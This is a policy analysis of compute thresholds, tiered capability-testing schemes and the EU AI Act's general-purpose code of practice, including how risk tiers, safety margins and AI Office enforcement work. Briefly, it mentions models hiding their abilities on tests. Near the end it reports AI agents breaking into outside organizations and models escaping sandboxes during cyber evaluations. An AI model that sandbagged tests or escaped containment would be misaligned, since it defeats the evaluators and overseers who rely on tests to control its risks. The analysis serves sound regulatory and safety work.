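The EU AI Act corrects its compute threshold only when a provider or the Commission produces evidence about a particular model. Under a tiered scheme, evaluators routinely gather that evidence by testing every model above a compute floor set in law, and the results determine how heavy each model's duties are. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill worked roughly this way, with a floor of 10^24 FLOP.

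### From notice to safeguards

Suppose the floor is 10^25 FLOP and a developer plans a run of 3 × 10^25. The scheme would then proceed in four steps:

1. Before training, the developer sends the regulator its compute estimate and a plan for testing.
2. During training, it protects the weights from theft, because nobody knows yet what the model will be able to do.
3. Once there is a usable version, evaluators test it for dangerous skills, such as breaking into computers or helping someone make a pathogen.
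4. If the scores are low, the developer drops most of the precautions and keeps light duties, such as reporting incidents. If they are high, it needs stronger security and safeguards against misuse, and perhaps permission to release the model.

Some companies already follow the last two steps voluntarily. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's policy as it then stood. If tests showed a model was well below the company's capability thresholds, Anthropic kept its existing ASL-2 safeguards. If the model had passed a threshold, Anthropic could deploy it only with the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. The chief executive and another company officer made the decision. A company that sets its own thresholds and runs its own tests can largely choose its own tier, so a law would need outside evaluators or fixed thresholds.

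### Why compute should not decide the safeguards

Heim and Koessler made the most detailed case for this structure. They note that measures that track risk closely, such as capability tests, are usually harder to carry out than looser measures, such as compute. They therefore argue that a legislature should attach light, reversible duties to the looser measures and reserve burdensome or irreversible duties for the closer ones. Compute is good enough for deciding which models to examine further, but too crude for deciding which safeguards a model needs, because a model trained with a lot of compute may turn out to be harmless.

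On this view, a compute threshold is meant to alert regulators to models that might be dangerous and make companies spend enough on testing whether they are. Precautions can also start at the threshold, as long as the developer can drop them once tests show that they are unnecessary. Heim and Koessler thought Executive Order 14110 mostly fitted this pattern, since it required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to report their test results and security measures. Heim and Koessler wanted developers to be able to relax their security after showing that a model was not very capable.

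Other regulators screen in the same way. In ecological risk assessments, the US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and studies it more fully only if it does.

One of their recommendations is out of date, though the rest of their argument still holds. In 2024 they advised counting only pre-training compute, because fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to it. Reasoning training now adds much more, so a floor should count compute from every stage of training, as the EU does.

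### Disagreements about users and cost

Several policy bodies agree that compute should be a first filter, but they disagree about how much to rely on it and what to add. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) advised against using compute alone and suggested that, if California used it at all, it might work best as an easy first screen. They would choose the main measure to suit the law's purpose, such as tests of dangerous skills for a law against misuse, or a model's impact, such as how many people use it, for a law about large-scale disruption. They also wanted regulators to be able to replace a measure as well as change its threshold.

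Researchers at the Institute for Law & AI are more favorable to compute. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, capability evaluations could be either a required test for models above the compute threshold or a separate way for the law to cover models below it. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) urged the California group to recommend capability thresholds specifically as the complement to compute. They gave their own views, not the Institute's, but Arnold, Bullock and colleagues took the same position in *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*.

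Arnold and Bernardo also proposed exemptions, such as one for a model that has not materially contributed to a given risk after months of use. This would work for common harms such as fraud, where a few months of use provide a lot of evidence, but it would not work well for rare disasters, because a model that could help with a bioweapon might go years before anyone used it that way.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, is the least enthusiastic about compute. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), which covers companies' voluntary policies, accepts compute "at best" as an initial filter, since a compute threshold may miss small harmful models and overload evaluators with large harmless ones. The Forum sees capability thresholds as a compromise between compute, which is easy to measure, and direct estimates of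 risk, which nobody can yet make reliably. It does not propose adding users or cost as criteria.

Heim and Koessler would consider adding the number of users as a trigger, to catch the most widely used models, because more users mean more chances for accidents and misuse. But nobody knows the number of users before release, and it is a poor measure of the risk that someone steals the weights. Regulators could therefore use it to add duties to a popular model later, such as closer monitoring, but not to replace the compute floor.

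The disagreement about cost is sharper. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests adding a cost condition, because falling prices bring smaller developers above a fixed FLOP threshold. Bommasani and colleagues thought costs were hard to compare between developers. They also warned against general measures of company size, since DeepSeek is influential but small, and some huge companies in other industries are only experimenting with AI. California nevertheless later used company revenue in SB 53. In a tiered scheme, a cost condition would do more harm than good at the floor, because it would exclude the cheap, efficient models that a low floor is meant to catch.

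### The invented example with a lower floor

In the invented example of 40 dangerous and 1,000 harmless models, evaluators tested only 30 dangerous and 50 harmless models under the "both" trigger. Suppose the legislature lowers the compute threshold until all 40 dangerous models and 300 harmless ones are above it. This is a limiting case, since no real threshold is likely to catch every dangerous model. The capability test still catches 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless ones.

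| Design | Capability tests | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models with full duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Both" with the higher threshold | 80 | 13 | 5 |
| Tiered scheme with the lower floor | 340 | 4 | 30 |
| Capability alone | 1,040 | 4 | 100 |
| "Either" with the higher threshold | 960 | 1 | 145 |

Under the tiered scheme, a model has the heavy duties only if it is above the compute floor and scores high in testing, so the scheme is a "both" trigger with a low compute threshold for those duties. The threshold can be low because a harmless model caught by the floor alone faces little more than a test. Testing exempts 270 of the 300 harmless models above the floor from the heavy duties, which all 300 would have if compute alone decided.

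Testing only models above the floor avoids 700 tests and 70 false positives compared with testing every model. It also misses no additional dangerous models, assuming none are below the floor. If 2 of the 40 dangerous models were below it, the scheme would miss about 6 instead of 4, and a better test would not catch those 2.

Compared with the higher threshold, the lower floor catches 9 additional dangerous models, but it also puts full duties on 25 additional harmless ones and requires 260 more tests. If tests were free, the lower floor would be worthwhile as long as missing a dangerous model is more than about 2.8 times as bad as putting full duties on a harmless one. That ratio rises to 5.7 if each test costs a tenth as much as the full duties, and to 17 if each test costs half as much. The argument for a low floor therefore depends heavily on keeping tests cheap.

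The figure of 30 harmless models may be too low. It is based on equal false alarm rates for large and small models, but large models tend to be more capable, so the test may wrongly flag them more often. At worst, all 100 harmless models that the test would flag are above the floor. A test of specific dangerous skills would reduce this problem, as it would for any "both" trigger.

### How low the floor should be

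In 2024, Heim and Koessler described three possible ranges for a compute threshold. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP or more would cover only models larger than any then in use. One between 10^25 and 10^26 would cover the leading models of the time, and one between 10^24 and 10^25 would also cover those just behind them. They called the lowest range very cautious, since it would burden many developers whose models later proved harmless. This objection is weaker against a tiered scheme, because most of those developers would only have to notify and test.

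They also suggested a safety buffer of about a factor of ten, to allow for better ways of improving models after pre-training. If the compute needed for a capability falls sixfold a year, efficiency gains alone use up that buffer in about 15 months. Regulators would have to lower the floor regularly or start with a larger buffer.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that open-weight models may need a lower threshold for some duties, because others can train them further and the developer cannot recall them. A tiered scheme suits open-weight models well, since testing them is not much use after release.

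### Using test results to reset the compute line

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes using evaluations to adjust the compute threshold itself. The paper calls for a worldwide "Compute Pause Button", a system for stopping any training run above a set amount of compute. It rejects capability tests as the main trigger because evaluators can test only for dangers they have thought of, but it would use a broad set of tests to track general performance. If a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best, regulators could lower the limit for later models. The limit would also include a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

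Suppose the limit is 10^26 FLOP and a new model matches the performance of 10^26 FLOP models with only 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Regulators would lower the limit to 4 × 10^25, or to 2 × 10^25 with a twofold margin. Even that margin could be too small, because on the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built, an error of 0.2 in a model's score corresponds to a 3.3-fold error in compute.

Unusually efficient models cause another problem. OpenAI's o1-mini slightly outscored GPT-4.5 on that scale, probably with less than 10^25 FLOP. A limit tied to the most efficient model would therefore fall below 10^25 and also cover much weaker models, such as the original GPT-4. Covering those models is a very serious error if the law bans training above the limit, but a minor one if it only requires a test. Evaluations are therefore more useful for setting a compute threshold for testing than for capping training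 compute.

In a tiered scheme, a test result affects the duties that apply to the tested model, while in this reverse design it affects later models. A regulator could use results both ways. If evaluators found a dangerous model just above the floor, others would probably exist below it, so the regulator should lower the floor. If, for a year, no model within a factor of ten of the floor came close to a dangerous score, the regulator could consider raising the floor.

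### Efficient models below the floor

Critics can fairly object that a compute floor may leave dangerous models untested. Ansari lists four techniques, identified in earlier research, for reaching frontier capability below a compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a small model into a larger one, or use more compute when the model answers questions. A floor of 10^26 FLOP would have exempted most of Anthropic's 2026 models from testing.

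Lowering the floor is the easiest remedy, but regulators would have to keep lowering it as methods improved, and each cut would bring in more small developers. The law could also count the original model's compute toward any modified version. Taken literally, that rule would require a new test for every trivial change to a large open-weight model. Arnold and Bernardo sensibly suggest letting developers file one set of paperwork for a group of similar models, while still applying rules against specific dangers to modified and distilled versions.

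Neither remedy covers an efficient model that an unknown lab trains from scratch. To cover such models, the law needs another provision, such as a power to designate individual models or a duty to report high scores on public benchmarks.

### Weak tests and false clearance

A low score releases the developer from duties, so a poor test can do more damage in a tiered scheme than under a rule based on compute alone. In the example, the test wrongly clears 4 of the 40 dangerous models. If its catch rate fell from 90 to 70 percent, it would clear 12. A compute threshold at the same low level would miss none, but would put full duties on all 300 harmless models.

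Heim and Koessler recommend that evaluators fine-tune a model and use other enhancements to bring out its full abilities, because the public will use the enhanced version. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say that auditors should state the assumptions behind their findings, and that the findings should lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. For example, a model's clearance could expire when the developer connects it to powerful new tools.

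The law could also require two low scores before exempting a model from full duties. In the example, 274 models pass the first test. Giving them a second, equally accurate test with independent errors would cut the average number of dangerous models missed from 4 to 0.4. It would also raise the number of tests from 340 to 614 and the number of harmless models with full duties from 30 to 57. The benefit would probably be smaller in practice, because a model that hides its abilities on one test may well do so on the next. Some duties, such as reporting incidents and retesting after major upgrades, should therefore remain whatever the score.

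### The cost of testing

Few people have the skills to test frontier models well. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialist organizations had only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI safety evaluations. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Starting from Epoch AI's count of 33 in mid-2025, that means roughly 20 to 78 new models a year. A few hundred people could probably test 20 models in depth, but 78 would be difficult, and lowering the floor to 10^24 FLOP would add many more. Brundage and colleagues also warn that a rush of demand could encourage auditors to do hasty, poor work.

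A compute floor lowers this cost by limiting which models must be tested. In his SB 1047 veto, Newsom asked whether the law should evaluate a system's actual risks regardless of its cost or compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replied that compute thresholds are the best available tool for reducing the burden of AI regulation. It is right about the burden, because somebody has to evaluate a model's risks before a law can depend on them, and without a floor every small developer might have to pay for that evaluation.

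But the burden of testing grows as the floor is lowered. Suppose a thorough test costs $200,000. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the computing power for a 10^25 FLOP run cost about $7 million. The test would add about 3 percent to that cost, but about 29 percent to the cost of a 10^24 FLOP run. Regulators could begin with a cheap automated test and save the thorough one for models that score high on it. If the cheap test cleared 200 of the 300 harmless models in the example and wrongly cleared 1 dangerous one, evaluators would need only 139 thorough tests. The scheme would miss about 5 dangerous models instead of 4, and only 10 harmless models would face full duties.

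### Defining the frontier by performance

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI by its performance instead of a compute floor, because performance is more directly related to risk than computing power or spending. They count general-purpose AI as frontier AI if, across many general benchmarks, it does at least as well as the best AI of a year earlier. They want independent auditors with access to confidential information to check the safety and security practices of companies that develop frontier AI.

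The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough idea of what this would cover. If Gemini 3 Pro's 154 was the best score in November 2025, any model that scored 154 or more would count as frontier AI a year later, regardless of how much compute it used. The definition would cover an efficient start-up's model that matched the best in the world and exclude a large, outdated chatbot.

All frontier developers would start at the lowest of four levels of audit assurance, which corresponds to the best current practice. The companies closest to the state of the art would soon move to the second level, where auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. Unlike in a tiered scheme, general performance determines who needs an audit and how thorough it should be. The audit may find dangerous test results, but they don't trigger it.

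Brundage and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. Companies can predict their compute or revenue more easily than their rank on benchmarks. A slowdown in AI progress would narrow the gap between this year's best score and last year's, leaving very few systems in scope. A specialized biology model could be dangerous but score badly on general benchmarks, so they suggest adding separate thresholds for particular dangers, any of which would bring a model into scope. They would also consider letting expert regulators grant quick exemptions to models that a threshold wrongly covers.

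They focus on closed models, and their definition concerns audits of companies, including how those companies use unreleased models internally. A legislature could still use the definition to fill the main gap in a tiered scheme. Compute would still determine who must give notice and protect the weights before training, when there are no test scores. A model below the compute floor would also need a test for dangerous skills if its general performance came within a year of the best models. General benchmarks are cheap enough for most small developers to run, and the regulator could run them on any publicly available model.

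## How the EU code of practice scales duties by risk tier

The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them and reduce the risks, but it does not specify how strong the safeguards must be. The code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, adds much of that detail. Under its Safety and Security chapter, safeguards depend on what tests show a model can do. Together, the Act and the code therefore work much like a tiered scheme with a compute floor of 10^25 FLOP.

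### Who follows the code

The Commission published the final text on July 10, 2025. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces it in full, along with a statement from the chairs and vice-chairs who led drafting of the chapter, including Zacherl. The chapter is for providers whose models the Act classifies as having systemic risk, usually because training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

Signing the code is voluntary. Providers that do not sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025). For signatories, enforcement focuses on whether they follow the code, according to the Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). However, following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act.

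The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. In addition, xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. According to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Meta and the major Chinese developers have not signed. They have the same duties under the Act if they offer such models in the EU, but do not have to use the code's tiers.

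### Risk tiers and acceptable risk

Each signatory writes a framework that explains how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. Every framework must cover four of these risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each of the four, the signatory defines risk tiers based on what a model can do, and may add other measures, such as how the model tends to behave. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached.

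The code does not supply the tiers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, offers a sample cyber tier in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). A model reaches that tier when it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. METR offers this as a template and does not claim that it would make the risk acceptable.

The framework also describes the safeguards for each tier and how the signatory decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The signatory can still develop, sell or use a model in a high tier if the safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. Otherwise, the signatory must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, then add safeguards and assess it again.

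These decisions must include a safety margin, because tests may not reveal everything a model can do, the model may improve later, and users may get around its safeguards. The code does not specify the size of the margin. With a twofold margin, for example, a signatory using METR's tier would apply its safeguards once a model could solve four-hour challenges.

Signatories also have to forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, with their assumptions, and the code attaches no penalty to a bad forecast. Forecasting helps with the main timing problem of capability triggers, because a company that expects to reach a tier next spring can improve its security before it has a model to test.

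### Tests during development

Signatories must do a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. During development they also run lighter tests, which can be automated, at "trigger points" that they choose and justify. The code suggests basing these points on time, training compute, stages of development, who has access to the model, the compute it uses when running, or the tools it can use. If the results are worrying, they must assess the model more broadly or deeply, or do the full assessment early.

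Training compute brings a model under the Act and can also determine when the developer tests it, but it does not determine the model's risk tier. The code gives no figure for the interval between tests. In METR's example, the developer tests the model each time its effective compute doubles. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods, so a run that uses each FLOP twice as efficiently has twice the effective compute.

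The model in the earlier example is trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP over 80 days from February 22, 2027. If the training methods do not change during the run and the developer counts doublings from 10^25 FLOP, tests are due on March 3, March 13, April 2 and May 12. The last interval is 40 days, half the run, and the model could learn a lot during it. Doublings are a reasonable guide because performance tends to rise with the logarithm of compute, but a developer worried about a sudden jump in skill would need extra tests.

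The framework may also be finished only after testing has begun. A signatory has to finalize it within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. If this developer notifies the Commission on February 15, the framework is due on March 15, after the first two tests. A company with an existing framework can compare the results with its tiers, but a new developer may not have tiers yet.

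Tests triggered only by raw compute would miss many of the gains from reasoning training, since a model such as o1 can improve a lot without its compute doubling. Effective compute would in principle reflect the improvement, but the developer would have to test the model to measure it. METR's example avoids this problem by also requiring tests after each stage of post-training, before the model gets new tools, and before more teams can use it.

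### Models similar to one already assessed

The code reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The comparison is separate for each risk. For cyberattacks, the new model must meet three conditions:

- The developer does not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm.
- Its scores on light benchmarks of general ability and of cyber skill are no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
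- There is no other known difference, such as weaker safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

The reference model must have passed a full assessment that the AI Office has received, or have been on the market before July 10, 2025. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The date rule lets a developer use an older model as a reference even if nobody assessed it under the code. This is convenient, but it treats the absence of known harm as evidence of safety, and that is weak evidence that a model won't cause a rare disaster.

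A developer is assumed to know its own models well enough to use them as reference models. To use another company's model, it would need all the information required for a full assessment, including the parameters. Open-weight releases provide the parameters but rarely everything else, such as details of the training data. The relief therefore mostly benefits companies with earlier models of their own. The retailer from the earlier example, whose first large model is a weak chatbot, would struggle to find a reference model, even though its chatbot may be no more dangerous than a leading company's old one.

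If a model qualifies for a given risk, the developer does not need independent outside evaluators to test it for that risk before release, and does not have to give outside researchers free access to study that risk afterward. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly update of its report to the AI Office and may not have to publish a summary of the report. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or take on the duties it had skipped.

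A separate exemption from the security duties covers any model less capable than at least one open-weight model. Like a similar exemption in the American diffusion rule, it could free many closed models now that open-weight models are so strong. Read literally, it also exempts a model early in training, until that model overtakes the best open-weight model. The developer would need to test the model often to know when that happens.

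### One model with low and high cyber results

Suppose the developer of the 8 × 10^25 FLOP model uses METR's sample tier with a twofold safety margin and has an earlier model that passed a full assessment.

In the first case, the finished model can solve only one-hour hacking challenges, and it scores no higher than the earlier model on general benchmarks or on tests for any of the four risks. It is similarly safe for all four.

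In the second case, the April 2 test shows that the model can already solve five-hour challenges, which is above the four-hour mark. The developer therefore treats the cyber tier as reached, with 40 days of training left. METR's example requires strong protection against theft of the weights before a developer builds such a model. A developer without that protection has to pause the run until it is in place. By the end of training, the model can solve twelve-hour challenges.

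| Duty | Low cyber results | High cyber results |
|---|---|---|
| Write a framework and send it to the AI Office | Yes | Yes |
| Run lighter tests during development | Yes | Yes, with broader tests as scores rise |
| Do a full assessment before release | Yes | Yes, and again after adding safeguards |
| Have outside evaluators test the model | No | Yes, if qualified ones are available |
| Protect the weights | Yes, unless an open-weight model is better | Yes, against most attackers in METR's example |
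| Limit misuse | As the lower tier requires | In METR's example, check the identity of users who want advanced cyber skills |
| Send a model report to the AI Office | Yes | Yes |
| Update the report every six months | No | Yes, while it is among the developer's most capable models |
| Give outside researchers free access after release | No | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the report | No | If needed to assess or reduce the risk |
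| Report serious incidents | Yes | Yes |

The deadlines for reporting incidents are the same in both cases. A developer has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

A model can also be in a low tier without qualifying for the reduced duties. If the new model could solve three-hour challenges and the earlier one could solve only one-hour challenges, the new model would still be below the cyber tier, even with the margin. But it would no longer be similarly safe, so outside evaluators would have to test it. A higher general score can have the same effect for all four risks, because every comparison includes general benchmarks. So most models that improve on their developer's previous best will need outside evaluation, whatever their tier.

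### How much the code leaves to developers

The drafters published three earlier versions of the code, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, according to Freshfields' *The Final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The March version, *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), had 16 commitments for providers of systemic-risk models, and the final text has 10. Some commitments were simply reorganized, but Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* found that the final version also removed detail on what risk frameworks should contain and relied more on general principles. The law firm thought the Commission might be hoping that companies would settle on common requirements, and warned that the requirements were unclear in the meantime.

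The code therefore lets two companies set very different thresholds for the same skill, as the FRONTIER Act would. If one sets its cyber tier at eight-hour challenges and the other at forty-hour challenges, a model that can solve twelve-hour challenges needs strong safeguards only at the first company. The rule that at least one tier must be beyond the model's reach does not prevent this, because a company can satisfy it by setting a tier very high.

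Companies did not design their existing policies to match. Anthropic's 2025 policy used its own capability thresholds, while a developer that copied METR's example would base its tiers on how long a task takes a human expert. Regulators cannot easily compare a threshold that describes dangerous help from a model with one measured in hours, even when both concern the same skill.

The code limits how lax a company can be. Signatories must justify their tiers, keep their frameworks at the state of the art, and send the AI Office an unredacted copy of each framework within five business days of approving it. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, though, the code does not have officials set minimum requirements. The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories, which the European Commission intended to use to apply the code consistently. The taskforce would be a good place to agree on shared tests, so that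 companies could keep different tiers but report results on the same scale.

In the invented example of 40 dangerous and 1,000 harmless models, 30 dangerous models and 50 harmless ones are above the compute threshold. Suppose every developer signs the code and sets its high tier at the score the capability test uses. The code would then require strong safeguards for 27 of these dangerous models and 5 of the harmless ones, and only the basic duties for the other 3 dangerous and 45 harmless models. If developers set laxer tiers that caught 60 percent of the dangerous models instead of 90 percent, 9 more dangerous models would have only the basic duties.

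The basic duties still apply after a low score, so the developers of the 3 dangerous models that the test wrongly clears still monitor them after release and report incidents, and someone may correct the mistake. Under a "both" trigger, the law would not cover these models at all. However, the developers of the 45 harmless models also still have to write frameworks, assess risks and report to the AI Office. A model in a low tier stays in the systemic-risk class unless its developer rebuts the presumption under Article 52 of the Act.

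In a statement that Zacherl reproduces, the chairs and vice-chairs said they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, but that hundreds of models might exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years. They urged the Commission to consider updating the threshold, adding capability-related criteria, and creating a quick, reliable way for providers to contest the presumption. A demanding set of basic duties makes more sense for a dozen leading companies than for a retailer with a mediocre chatbot, although smaller companies can give less detail in their reports.

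The chapter places no duties on developers for the 10 dangerous models below the compute threshold unless the Commission designates those models. A company without any systemic-risk models can sign voluntarily, but the developer of an efficient hacking model has little reason to do so. More precise tiers would not help with these models, because the tiers apply only once a model is in the systemic-risk class.

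### Enforcement since August 2026

On August 2, 2026, the AI Office gained powers that make the tiers easier to check. According to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, the Office can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate models and require access to them (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). Officials no longer have to rely on a company's own assessment that a model belongs in a low tier.

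The AI Office has few people to do the checking. The drafters wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 staff, but its 36-person evaluation unit can probably test only a few leading models closely and review the rest on paper.

The first formal requests for information, in late August, were more about how companies carry out their safeguards than how they define tiers. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Some providers did not receive these questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. Separate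 requests about copyright went to more than 30 companies.

The Commission's tone sharpened in September, when spokesman Thomas Regnier was asked about incidents in which AI agents had broken into outside organizations. He said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The AI Office later sent OpenAI and Anthropic information requests about the incidents, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026).

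*EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report of December 4 that the AI Office could open formal proceedings against the two companies that month, though the decision might slip into January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies two days later.

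OpenAI's models escaped during cybersecurity evaluations, the kind of test a cyber tier depends on. To find the most a model can do, the code requires developers to give evaluators suitable tools and, where appropriate, a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Testing a model with strong hacking skills this way is dangerous. The code's security measures include sandboxes, which isolate a model from other systems, but a developer must choose the sandbox's strength before it knows how capable the model is. The developer's best evidence at that point will be the forecasts and the lighter tests done during training.
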